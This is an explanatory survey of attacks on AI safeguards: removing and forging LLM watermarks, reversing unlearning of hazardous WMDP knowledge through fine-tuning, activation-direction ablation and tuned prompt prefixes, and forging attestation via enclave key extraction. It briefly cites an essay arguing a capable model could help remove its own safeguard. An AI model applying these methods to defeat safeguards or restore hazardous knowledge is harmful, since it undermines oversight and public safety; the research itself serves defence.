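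An attacker doesn't need to preserve the original text to remove a watermark. For example, a student who wants to hide an essay's origin can hand in a different essay that would get the same grade.

So the attacker takes a random walk through the good responses. At each step, a program replaces a short stretch of the text at random. If the result is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise tries another change. After enough steps, the walk's position no longer depends on where it began. Nothing along the way involved the secret key, so the final text is no more connected to the key than a stranger's essay would be, and the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text. The attack therefore succeeds with probability of at least about

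(1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist)

where ε_pos is the detector's false-positive rate and ε_dist measures how much the end of the walk still depends on the start. The main theorem gives half of this, because it assumes that the walk works only when the original text is of at least median quality. A defender can push the attacker's success down only by accepting more false accusations.

The theorem doesn't specify how many steps are enough. That number, the mixing time, could be very large for a long document, and the experiments did not run the walk that far. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news passages generated by Llama 2. A much weaker model replaced a few words at a time, and other models judged the quality. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, a variant with a single fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for EXP, which leaves the model's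 probabilities unchanged. GPT-4 rated the results less than 0.1 worse than the originals on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the attack stopped once z dropped below 1.645, which required access to the detector's score. A real attacker often lacks that access. A better judge of quality also costs more. Zhang and colleagues imagine a student who takes a week over one assignment and pays hundreds of dollars to use GPT-4 as the judge.

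The theorem does not cover weak watermarks, which resist only a stated set of changes. These can still catch people who copy and paste, or keep machine-written text out of training data. The theorem also does not cover prompts with only one good answer, but no watermark can mark such an answer. The walk preserves quality rather than meaning, so it is less useful to someone who needs to keep a particular photograph or set of claims. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain ground, since better models are better judges of quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that strong watermarks are impossible and propose certificates with no claim of universal robustness.

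### What "undetectable" watermarks prove

In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined a watermark that no efficient test can detect without the key. Christ and Gunn built a sturdier version in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Their secret key is a long list of hidden rules, each requiring a few particular bits of a string to add up to an even number. A random string would satisfy about half of the rules, while the encoder's strings satisfy noticeably more. To anyone without the key, these strings look random. The model uses such a string in place of its usual random choices. The detector recovers an imperfect copy of the string from the text and counts how many rules it satisfies.

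The proofs cover three properties. Undetectability means that no efficient observer can tell marked output from ordinary output, so the mark cannot visibly harm quality. Soundness means that the detector almost never flags a text that someone wrote independently of the key. Robustness means that the detector still works after limited changes to the text. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves robustness even against attackers who know the secret key, but only for "a small number of edits".

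These proofs don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the random walk may change every word in the text. They also don't rule out forgery. The public-key version is designed to let anyone embed the mark, though only the holder of the secret key can detect it.

The proofs also leave open how large the codes must be in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked this out for the only practical construction in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. Xiaoyun Wang, whose team broke MD5, is again a co-author. At some settings, an outsider with the public key can detect the mark with 2^22 operations, which a phone can do in an instant. The researchers tested their two detection attacks on marked output from DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion, and both attacks succeeded every time at certain settings. Larger parameters and a better way of generating keys stop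 both attacks.

Their removal attack is harder to prevent. It identifies which bits of the code are already wrong and damages only the correct ones, so a permitted amount of damage pushes the total number of errors over the limit. The text scheme has at most 75 bits of security against this attack at the sizes they studied. The million machines imagined earlier could do that much work in about nine hours. Reaching 128 bits would take a code of more than 2^24 bits, about 30 times what fits in the longest output they considered. Wang and colleagues also found that the text scheme barely works as a watermark, because its own detector misses the watermark at reasonable text quality.

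### Removal experiments since 2025

The random walk is slow, and ordinary paraphrasing is often enough to remove a watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested freely available paraphrasing tools on watermarked texts. After paraphrasing, the detector missed every KGW and Unigram text it had previously caught, and 58 of the 59 SynthID texts. But it had caught only 20% of SynthID texts before paraphrasing, and SynthID detection wrongly flagged 5.4% of human texts.

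*Vaporizer* (2026) seems to contradict the forensic study, since its best paraphraser defeated SynthID only 14% of the time. The results differ largely because the two studies define success differently. *Vaporizer* required the average score to fall below ½, the level expected of unmarked text, so even text with no watermark would pass only about half the time. The forensic study required only that the detector no longer flag the text. Together, the results suggest that paraphrasing leaves traces of the SynthID watermark, but too few for a detector to flag.

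Attackers can also train a paraphraser to remove watermarks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that Diaa and colleagues did this in 2025 by training one against known watermark designs with a made-up key. Their paraphraser evaded every watermark they tested, including designs it had not been trained on, with negligible loss of quality and without querying a detector.

For images, *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 pairs of attack and victim schemes on two datasets and found that adding a new watermark to an image often erases the old one. *MarkNull* (2026) is the most direct test of a deployed system. Its researchers attacked 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and asked Gemini whether each still carried the SynthID watermark. The watermark survived one of the older attacks but suffered what they call "catastrophic failure" under stronger ones. The sample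 is small, and asking a chatbot is an indirect way to read a detector.

No comparable test exists for Claude's text watermark, although removal tools appeared within days of the announcement. One collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in a week, according to Nemecek and colleagues. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) found that the tools mostly strip hidden characters and file metadata, which does not affect a watermark in the choice of words. Users could not tell whether the tools worked because there was no public detector.

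### Forgery experiments

To forge a KGW mark, an attacker collects marked text, works out which words the key makes more likely after which others, and writes new text with the same bias. The attacker needs to learn only part of this pattern. If a forger correctly chooses favoured words for a fraction q of a text of T words and leaves the rest to chance, the expected z-score is q√T. Reaching z = 4 takes q = 28% at 200 words but only 14% at 800. Longer text therefore makes a mark easier to forge, although it also makes the mark harder to remove.

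Jovanović and colleagues published a practical attack of this kind in 2024. It worked on KGW when the attacker knew which pseudorandom function the scheme used, and Chen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025. The version of the 2024 attack in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) learns from 2,000 passages of 200 tokens each, about as much text as three novels.

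Schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, as SynthID can, are harder to learn from text alone. But Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can steal such a watermark using a detector that returns a score for each sentence. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report scores so that outsiders can audit them, but the same scores would help forgers. In August Anthropic promised a public detection service without saying what it would return.

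A forger must also know that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect one in Claude from the outside by having models write a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If a keyed watermark is active, the last digits should shift the choice in the same direction whatever sentence surrounds them. In September, the share of Claude Fable 5.1's most-chosen fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two unmarked Claude models. The result under the planned analysis was still "inconclusive", because Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across digits. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a swing of 59 points.

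Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5, one of the two previously unmarked models, as watermarked. Its swing on the same prompts had grown from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and the pattern closely matched Fable's. The other newly marked model, Haiku 4.5, showed almost no effect. Desyatirikov did not try to recover a key or forge a mark, but thinks the models probably share keys. If so, whatever a forger learned from one model would help with the others.

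Image watermarks are no safer. In *PGID* (2026), the standard detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged images, and almost none could find a watermark after a removal attack. The paper's own detection method reversed both results for the attacks it tested.

Designers have trouble preventing both removal and forgery. Unigram uses a fixed green list, so changing one word doesn't affect the colour of the next. In the 200-word example, an editor would have to change about 52% of the words to remove the watermark, instead of 31%. But a forger has only one list to learn. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) study an adaptive attacker who reads the published design and exploits this trade-off, erasing the marks that are hard to learn and forging the ones that survive rewording. Every existing text watermark they compared failed. Their own design, which takes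 its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, lost about half its signal, while the best alternative lost two thirds.

### The dates

Most watermark designers make claims too weak for a theoretical break to contradict. Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed only that removing the KGW watermark requires changing a significant fraction of the words, and Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. Paraphrasing therefore defeats the purpose of these watermarks without disproving their designers' claims. For this reason, the table lists the impossibility theorem as the theoretical weakness in every row but the last. Pseudorandom codes came with precise security claims, so they can be broken in the cryptographer's sense.

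| Scheme | Introduced | Theoretical weakness | Practical break | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | January 2023 | November 2023 | Removal November 2023; forgery 2024 | None |
| Unigram, EXP | 2023 | November 2023 | Removal November 2023 | None |
| SynthID-Text | 2024 | November 2023, before launch | Removal by 2026 in the public version; none published for deployed versions | None; Claude adopted it in August 2026 |
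| SynthID for images | 2023 | November 2023 | Removal August 2026, on 20 images | None |
| Pseudorandom codes | February 2024 | December 2025 | Detection December 2025, at some settings | None |

KGW had no warning interval, because the theorem and the working attack appeared in the same paper. The exposure interval has not ended for any of these schemes, and the use of SynthID has grown since researchers showed how to remove watermarks of its kind. OpenAI came closest to a withdrawal. In 2023 it retired a classifier that tried to recognise AI text without a watermark, citing low accuracy. In 2024 it explained why it had decided not to release a text watermark it had built. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that the watermark was easy to remove, that even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations, and that it would burden non-native speakers who rely on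 AI to help them write.

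## Unlearning: how removed knowledge comes back

An attacker who defeats unlearning recovers the model's knowledge of a whole subject at once and can keep the restored model, whereas a paraphraser removes a watermark from only one text at a time.

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a fact among them and erase it, so most unlearning methods train the finished model a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops producing the unwanted material.

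### Deleting and hiding

Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining for every deletion costs too much, so developers approximate the result and need a way to tell whether the approximation worked.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of unlearning. A model that learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 has slightly different weights than it would have if the true year had been 1949. After perfect unlearning, the weights would give no clue about which year was correct. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U the unlearning procedure, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

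A model that only hides a fact can pass the same quiz as one that has lost it. An attacker can recover a hidden fact without already knowing it, but a deleted fact comes back only if someone who already knows it teaches it to the model again. Some unlearning methods don't try to delete anything. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of thirteen unlearning methods, describes a family that leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model's inputs, activations or outputs while it runs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the interference.

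### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (October 2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a Llama model forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what the model would have written if it had never been trained on the books, then fine-tuned it to write that. When asked to complete a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the altered model named "a talking cat and a dragon".

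Two groups had recovered the books' contents by February 2024. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) fed the model optimised numbers in place of ordinary words, and it correctly named Ron, Hermione and Harry's godfather. Aengus Lynch and colleagues found that changing the format of a question was sometimes enough. They could also read the facts from the model's internal activity about as often as from the original model's. In April, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported an even simpler attack, asking in Russian.

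### RMU and the WMDP test

Making a model forget a novel is mostly a demonstration. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Its method, first called CUT and now RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

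RMU needs a "forget set" of text on the hazardous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = E_forget ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Here M(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer for token t, M₀(t) is the original model's list for the same token, and E is an average over the tokens in each set.

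The first term causes the forgetting. It is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, c·u, where u is a fixed random direction and c sets the size. These activations carry no information about the text, so the later layers can't process it and the model writes gibberish. The second term limits the damage by penalising any change in how the model processes ordinary text, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

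This formula rewards the model for scrambling its activations when a hazardous subject comes up, not for losing facts. Li and colleagues also adjusted only three neighbouring layers, so anything stored in the others stayed there.

They tested the method on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions on the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it rates most probable. Random guessing scores 25%, so successful unlearning should lower WMDP accuracy to about 25% without changing accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

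The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Its overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy on the virology section fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method also removed a good deal of harmless knowledge.

Li and colleagues reported that simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely beat guessing, which they took as evidence that their method does more than hide information. They also reported that an automated search for jailbreaks, which needed fewer than 50 steps against an unprotected model, still failed after 2,500 steps and seven hours against the unlearned one, though they tried it on only two questions. They acknowledged that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge and that their method does not stop people from relearning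 it in open-weight models.

### How much came back, and at what cost

Both robustness claims failed within months. In July 2024 Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai raised the biology score to 54.2% by cancelling a single direction in the activations. In August a team that included Nathaniel Li, the WMDP paper's first author, got past RMU with hand-written conversations.

The fullest set of attacks came in September 2024, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared RMU with ordinary refusal training and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make given answers less likely. All three methods reduced biology accuracy from 64.4% to between 28% and 30%. The table shows how much of that loss each attack reversed, calculated from the published scores.

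| Kind of attack | What it took | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the forbidden subject | 5 examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Further training on harmless biology | 10 examples | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | No training | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Pruning, a compression technique | Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 70% | 31% | 62% |
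| Changed prompt | One prefix, tuned on 6 questions | 70% | 47% | 58% |

The second row is the most damaging for RMU. The ten passages contain none of the hazardous facts, so the model must still have had them after unlearning. NPO held up better, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

The earlier robustness tests missed this because RMU fills the activations with noise, which defeats both classifiers that read the activations and standard jailbreak searches. Łucki and colleagues made their search adaptive by looking for prefixes that kept the model from recognising the subject and so prevented the noise.

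Multiple-choice scores overstate some of these recoveries. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. An attack that raises a model's score from 30% to 54% may therefore have restored some of its skill at guessing as well as its knowledge. Scores of 62% or more are harder to attribute to guessing. Łucki and colleagues also note that a model attacked with a prefix often gave wrong and overconfident answers in conversation, even when it chose the right multiple-choice answers.

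Deeb and Roger's test, published in October 2024, separates hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge more cleanly. They split a set of unrelated facts into five parts, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four parts (628 facts) and quizzed it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the fifth part must come from what the weights still held. They measured

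recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and found at least 88% for every method they tried, including RMU, on facts the model had learned in its original training. Stronger unlearning didn't help. Even when they pushed RMU until the model had lost most of its other abilities, retraining still brought the forgotten years back.

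The measure somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% means that most of the above-chance knowledge, about 79%, returned.

Unlearning worked better when Deeb and Roger applied it to invented birthdays they had first taught the model. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Knowledge added late may be easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts for convenience, so those tests may overstate how well a method would work on real hazardous knowledge.

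### Training against the attacker

If a few examples can undo unlearning, a developer can try to include the attack in the training. In August 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. It starts from a model that has already been through unlearning and repeats a cycle. The software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for several steps, measures how much hazardous ability the attacker regained, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. The whole objective is to minimise

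λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over a collection of simulated attacks and the second term again protects ordinary abilities.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the model for staying maximally uncertain about hazardous text throughout the attack than by rewarding it for making the attacker's error as large as possible. In the second case, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly.

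The first version of the paper claims resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests 28 attacks. A later version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and tests 26 attacks. The threat model excludes jailbreaks and assumes the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what the model originally cost to train.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, against the kinds of attack that each defence's own paper said it could withstand. Small changes to the tests defeated both defences. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on 10,000 examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran the attack five times with different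 random seeds, and found that this alone could make the defence fail. TAR was similarly sensitive to the random seed. Other failures came from using a different implementation of the same attack, adjusting its settings, or rewording the template for the test questions.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should copy the way laboratories rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, but a buyer knows what it means. Claims about unlearning have rarely been that specific about the attacks they cover.

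### Never teaching it in the first place

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the hazardous material from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. A keyword filter passed more than 90% of documents immediately. In one version of the pipeline, a small classifier reviewed the rest and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training needed, and the models showed no clear loss of other abilities.

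The filtered models withstood far more retraining than any earlier safeguard. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, the models still had less of the removed knowledge than an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a rival method called circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had never contained the knowledge.

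The attack was still cheap. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and ran for 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. The experiment shows that an attacker has to spend more than that, but not how much more. Scientific papers on the subject remain available, and someone with a larger budget could keep training the model on them.

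Filtering also gave no protection when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models used the passage as well as unfiltered ones did. An attacker can get much the same effect by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this attack, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to find the passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a model that can reason over many documents its user doesn't understand.

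### Newer methods and tests

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), unlearning with standard NPO is easy to reverse because it leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its loss, and a small change to the weights is enough to push it out. One remedy is to train the model to keep its loss low even after the most damaging small change. The survey reports that this matches TAR's robustness with far less computation. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that the mechanism behind relearning is still poorly understood.

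The latest result is in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), which adds a new method, BECON, to NPO. Plain NPO's unlearning score fell from 0.74 to 0.37 after an attacker retrained the model on 60 examples from the forget set. With BECON, the score after the attack was 0.64. The score seems to be the share of biology questions the model gets wrong, since 0.74 is close to the 75% expected from guessing. If so, the attack raised accuracy to about 63% with plain NPO but only 36% with BECON. That is a clear improvement on a test that RMU failed with five examples. But the filtered models withstood a far larger attack, and nobody outside the project had yet had time to try an adaptive attack on BECON.

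Testing has also become more systematic. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, because earlier papers had each chosen their own attacks and measures. Testing may still be too narrow if it concentrates on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or activations using far fewer resources, without changing the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple methods defeat defences built to resist fine-tuning.

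Few developers publish such tests before a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before releasing it.

### Released weights and stored ciphertext

When a model stays on its developer's servers, most attackers can only send it prompts. The developer can watch for attacks, block users and replace the model when somebody finds a weakness. Unlearning is then one defense among several. RMU was intended for this setting.

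Publishing a model's weights removes the other layers of protection because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or filter its inputs and outputs. An attacker who fails to recover the removed knowledge today can keep the model and try again whenever someone publishes a better method, just as a spy agency can store ciphertext until it is able to decrypt it. Unlearning therefore has to hold for as long as the knowledge stays dangerous, since the developer can't apply later improvements to copies that people have already downloaded.

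Suppose each year brings a 10% chance that someone finds an easy way to reverse a particular unlearning method. A developer who replaces a closed model after one year runs a 10% risk of this, but a released model whose hidden knowledge stays dangerous for ten years has about a 65% chance of losing its protection in that time, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35.

The comparison with ciphertext is limited because an old model can be replaced, while a secret message may have no substitute. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six to twelve months, so an attacker may soon find it easier to download a newer model that never went through unlearning than to restore the removed knowledge in an old one. The old safeguard would then stop mattering, but the newer model would be a worse problem.

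Attacks are also likely to require less human effort over time. The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that a capable model can help with the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, possibly one of its own. Much of the work in these attacks is tuning settings and rerunning experiments, which AI agents can already do.

### From claim to refutation

The table counts months between the first public version of each claim and the first published result against it.

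| Claim | Made | Refuted | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has forgotten Harry Potter | October 2023 | February 2024 | 4 months |
| RMU does more than hide knowledge | March 2024 | July 2024 | 4 months |
| RMU resists jailbreaks | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months |
| RepNoise resists harmful fine-tuning | May 2024 | October 2024, by Deeb and Roger | 5 months |
| TAR resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months |
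| Data filtering resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | August 2025 | None known | 16 months so far |

The five refuted claims lasted between four and five months. Every refutation was an attack carried out on a real model, so users had no advance warning. Even among the untested designs in NIST's post-quantum competition, only 21 of 69 failed in little more than a year.

Five claims are a small sample, and two of them concern the same method, RMU. All five were also ambitious enough to attract attackers, which may not be true of many other claims about unlearning.

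Data filtering is the only entry not yet broken, so survival analysis treats it as a censored observation at 16 months. It has lasted more than three times as long as any other entry. But its designers' test models are small and were never meant to compete with commercial ones, so attackers have little reason to put much effort into breaking them.

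## Compute attestation: proving what a chip has run

Compute attestation has two weak points, the signature scheme it relies on and the signing key stored in the chip.

The technology grew out of confidential computing, in which a company sends private data or model weights to a rented machine and wants proof that even the cloud provider's staff cannot read them. Export-control officials worry instead about smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would also want to check that each other's data centres ran only declared work.

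The likely adversary differs between these uses. Manufacturers designed attestation for cloud customers, who fear a dishonest administrator or a thief. The building's owner wants to keep both out. Under an export rule or a treaty, the suspect owns the chips, controls the building and may have years to take the hardware apart.

### From a fused key to a verifier's decision

AI systems run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing built in. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the design together from patents, talks and experiments. Attestation works like this:

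1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into each chip's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip's private key must stay secret, and so must the key Nvidia signs with.
2. When the chip starts, permanent boot code loads the firmware, checks Nvidia's signature on it and hashes it. This hash is called a measurement. Nobody must be able to alter the boot code, because every later measurement depends on it.
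3. The chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from measurements taken during start-up. It uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the new one. The private half of the attestation key must stay secret too.
4. A verifier, which is a program acting for whoever wants the evidence, requests a report. The chip returns 64 measurement records and its firmware and driver versions, signed with the attestation key. The signature must also cover a fresh random number from the verifier, or the owner could replay an old report.
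5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that runs from the attestation key, through the chip's identity, to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the machine under test could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. The root's private key must stay secret, and the revocation list must be current.
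6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of acceptable measurements and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means rejection. The list must be correct, and the verifier itself must run where the machine's owner can't interfere with it.

That last condition makes trust in the GPU depend on the machine's main processor, the CPU. The verifier normally runs in an enclave, a protected area of the CPU and its memory that the operating system and its administrators can't read or change. Intel states in its documentation that trust in a GPU enclave depends on the CPU enclave. A GPU's report is therefore weak evidence unless the CPU has also passed attestation, with its own key and its own manufacturer's root certificate.

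A genuine GPU report covers the firmware, drivers and security settings, but not the model being trained. The CPU enclave can measure the program it loads, so a regulator could look for the hash of an approved training program, but someone would first have to inspect that program.

### Enclaves from SGX to TEE.fail

Intel introduced its enclave technology, SGX, in 2015. In August 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published an attack called Foreshadow. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When the guess is wrong, they discard the result, but traces of it remain in fast temporary memory. Foreshadow used those traces to read an enclave's secrets, including Intel's attestation keys. Anyone with such a key could sign a report for an enclave that didn't exist. Intel responded by updating the processors' microcode, internal instructions that can be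 changed after sale. Verifiers could then reject machines without the update.

Other attacks followed every year or two. Plundervolt (2019) caused errors inside enclaves by lowering the processor's voltage, and SGAxe (2020) extracted attestation keys again. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors in 2021, and machines vulnerable to a 2022 attack kept their trusted status for months after the attack was disclosed. In 2023 and 2024, researchers also attacked the newer enclaves, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines. Manufacturers could respond to most of these attacks with updates.

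The physical attacks of 2025 are harder to repair. Intel had adopted a simpler form of encryption so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers, instead of 512 megabytes. This encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can observe the ciphertext by fitting a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The attacker can't decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

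| Attack | Made public | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, older memory (DDR4) | Under €50 | Reads and alters protected data |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Intel SGX, older memory (DDR4) | Under $1,000 | Extracts an attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current memory (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |

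The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues in Birmingham. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a memory interposition setup they built with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts. They note that earlier work, from 2020, had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, which they think was a vast overestimate. If they are right, an attacker could probably have afforded one years before anyone published the method, and the price has fallen less than the apparent 170-fold. That apparent drop is much steeper than the 25-fold drop for SHA-1 collisions between 2017 and 2020. Accounts of the time needed differ. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*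 (2025) quotes a report of three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company uses enclaves, gives about fifteen.

Once they had a key, the TEE.fail researchers could sign a report for any Intel machine. According to the essay, they forged one with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

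The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, although nobody extracted a key from a GPU. The researchers forged the CPU's attestation, then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads without enclave protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

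SGX was about three years old when Foreshadow broke it. Intel first offered TDX through selected cloud providers in January 2023 and released it generally that December, so it was less than three years old when TEE.fail extracted its keys. The youngest scheme to break in the GAUGE chronology was 6 years old, or 5 using the earlier date for MD4. Both enclave technologies were therefore younger when they lost their attestation keys than any scheme in the chronology was when it broke.

 

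### When the owner is the attacker

After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel has also indicated that microcode can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. The exposure interval will therefore last as long as people rely on those processors.

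For a cloud customer, the makers' position is reasonable. The large cloud companies protect their data centres with guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an intruder would have to attach a device to a live server unnoticed. Chuang and colleagues report that after their disclosure, several blockchain projects moved towards checking that an enclave sits in a known, secure data centre. Intel has designed a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, although according to the essay, the tools had not yet shipped.

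These repairs don't help a regulator who distrusts the owner. The regulator may know exactly who holds the hardware, but the owner employs the guards. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs costs $300 million, so a $1,000 interposer adds about three parts in a million to the owner's costs. The owner can also practise on spare machines and doesn't need to hide the work from anyone in the building.

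The GPU itself may be harder to attack, because its memory sits inside the same package as the processor and an interposer can't reach it. But Nvidia leaves that memory unencrypted and relies on access controls. Its threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections, which Gu and colleagues say the designers considered highly impractical. That assumption is weaker for a government with a semiconductor laboratory. There is also little outside evidence on whether the GPU is harder to attack, since *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) still describes the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect.

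### Checkable training records

A verifier who can't trust the chip could check the training instead. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves a model's weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used in between. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights W_t, and compares its own result, W′, with the next saved weights. It accepts the record if

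‖W′ − W_(t+1)‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because two GPUs round numbers slightly differently even when they run the same training. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

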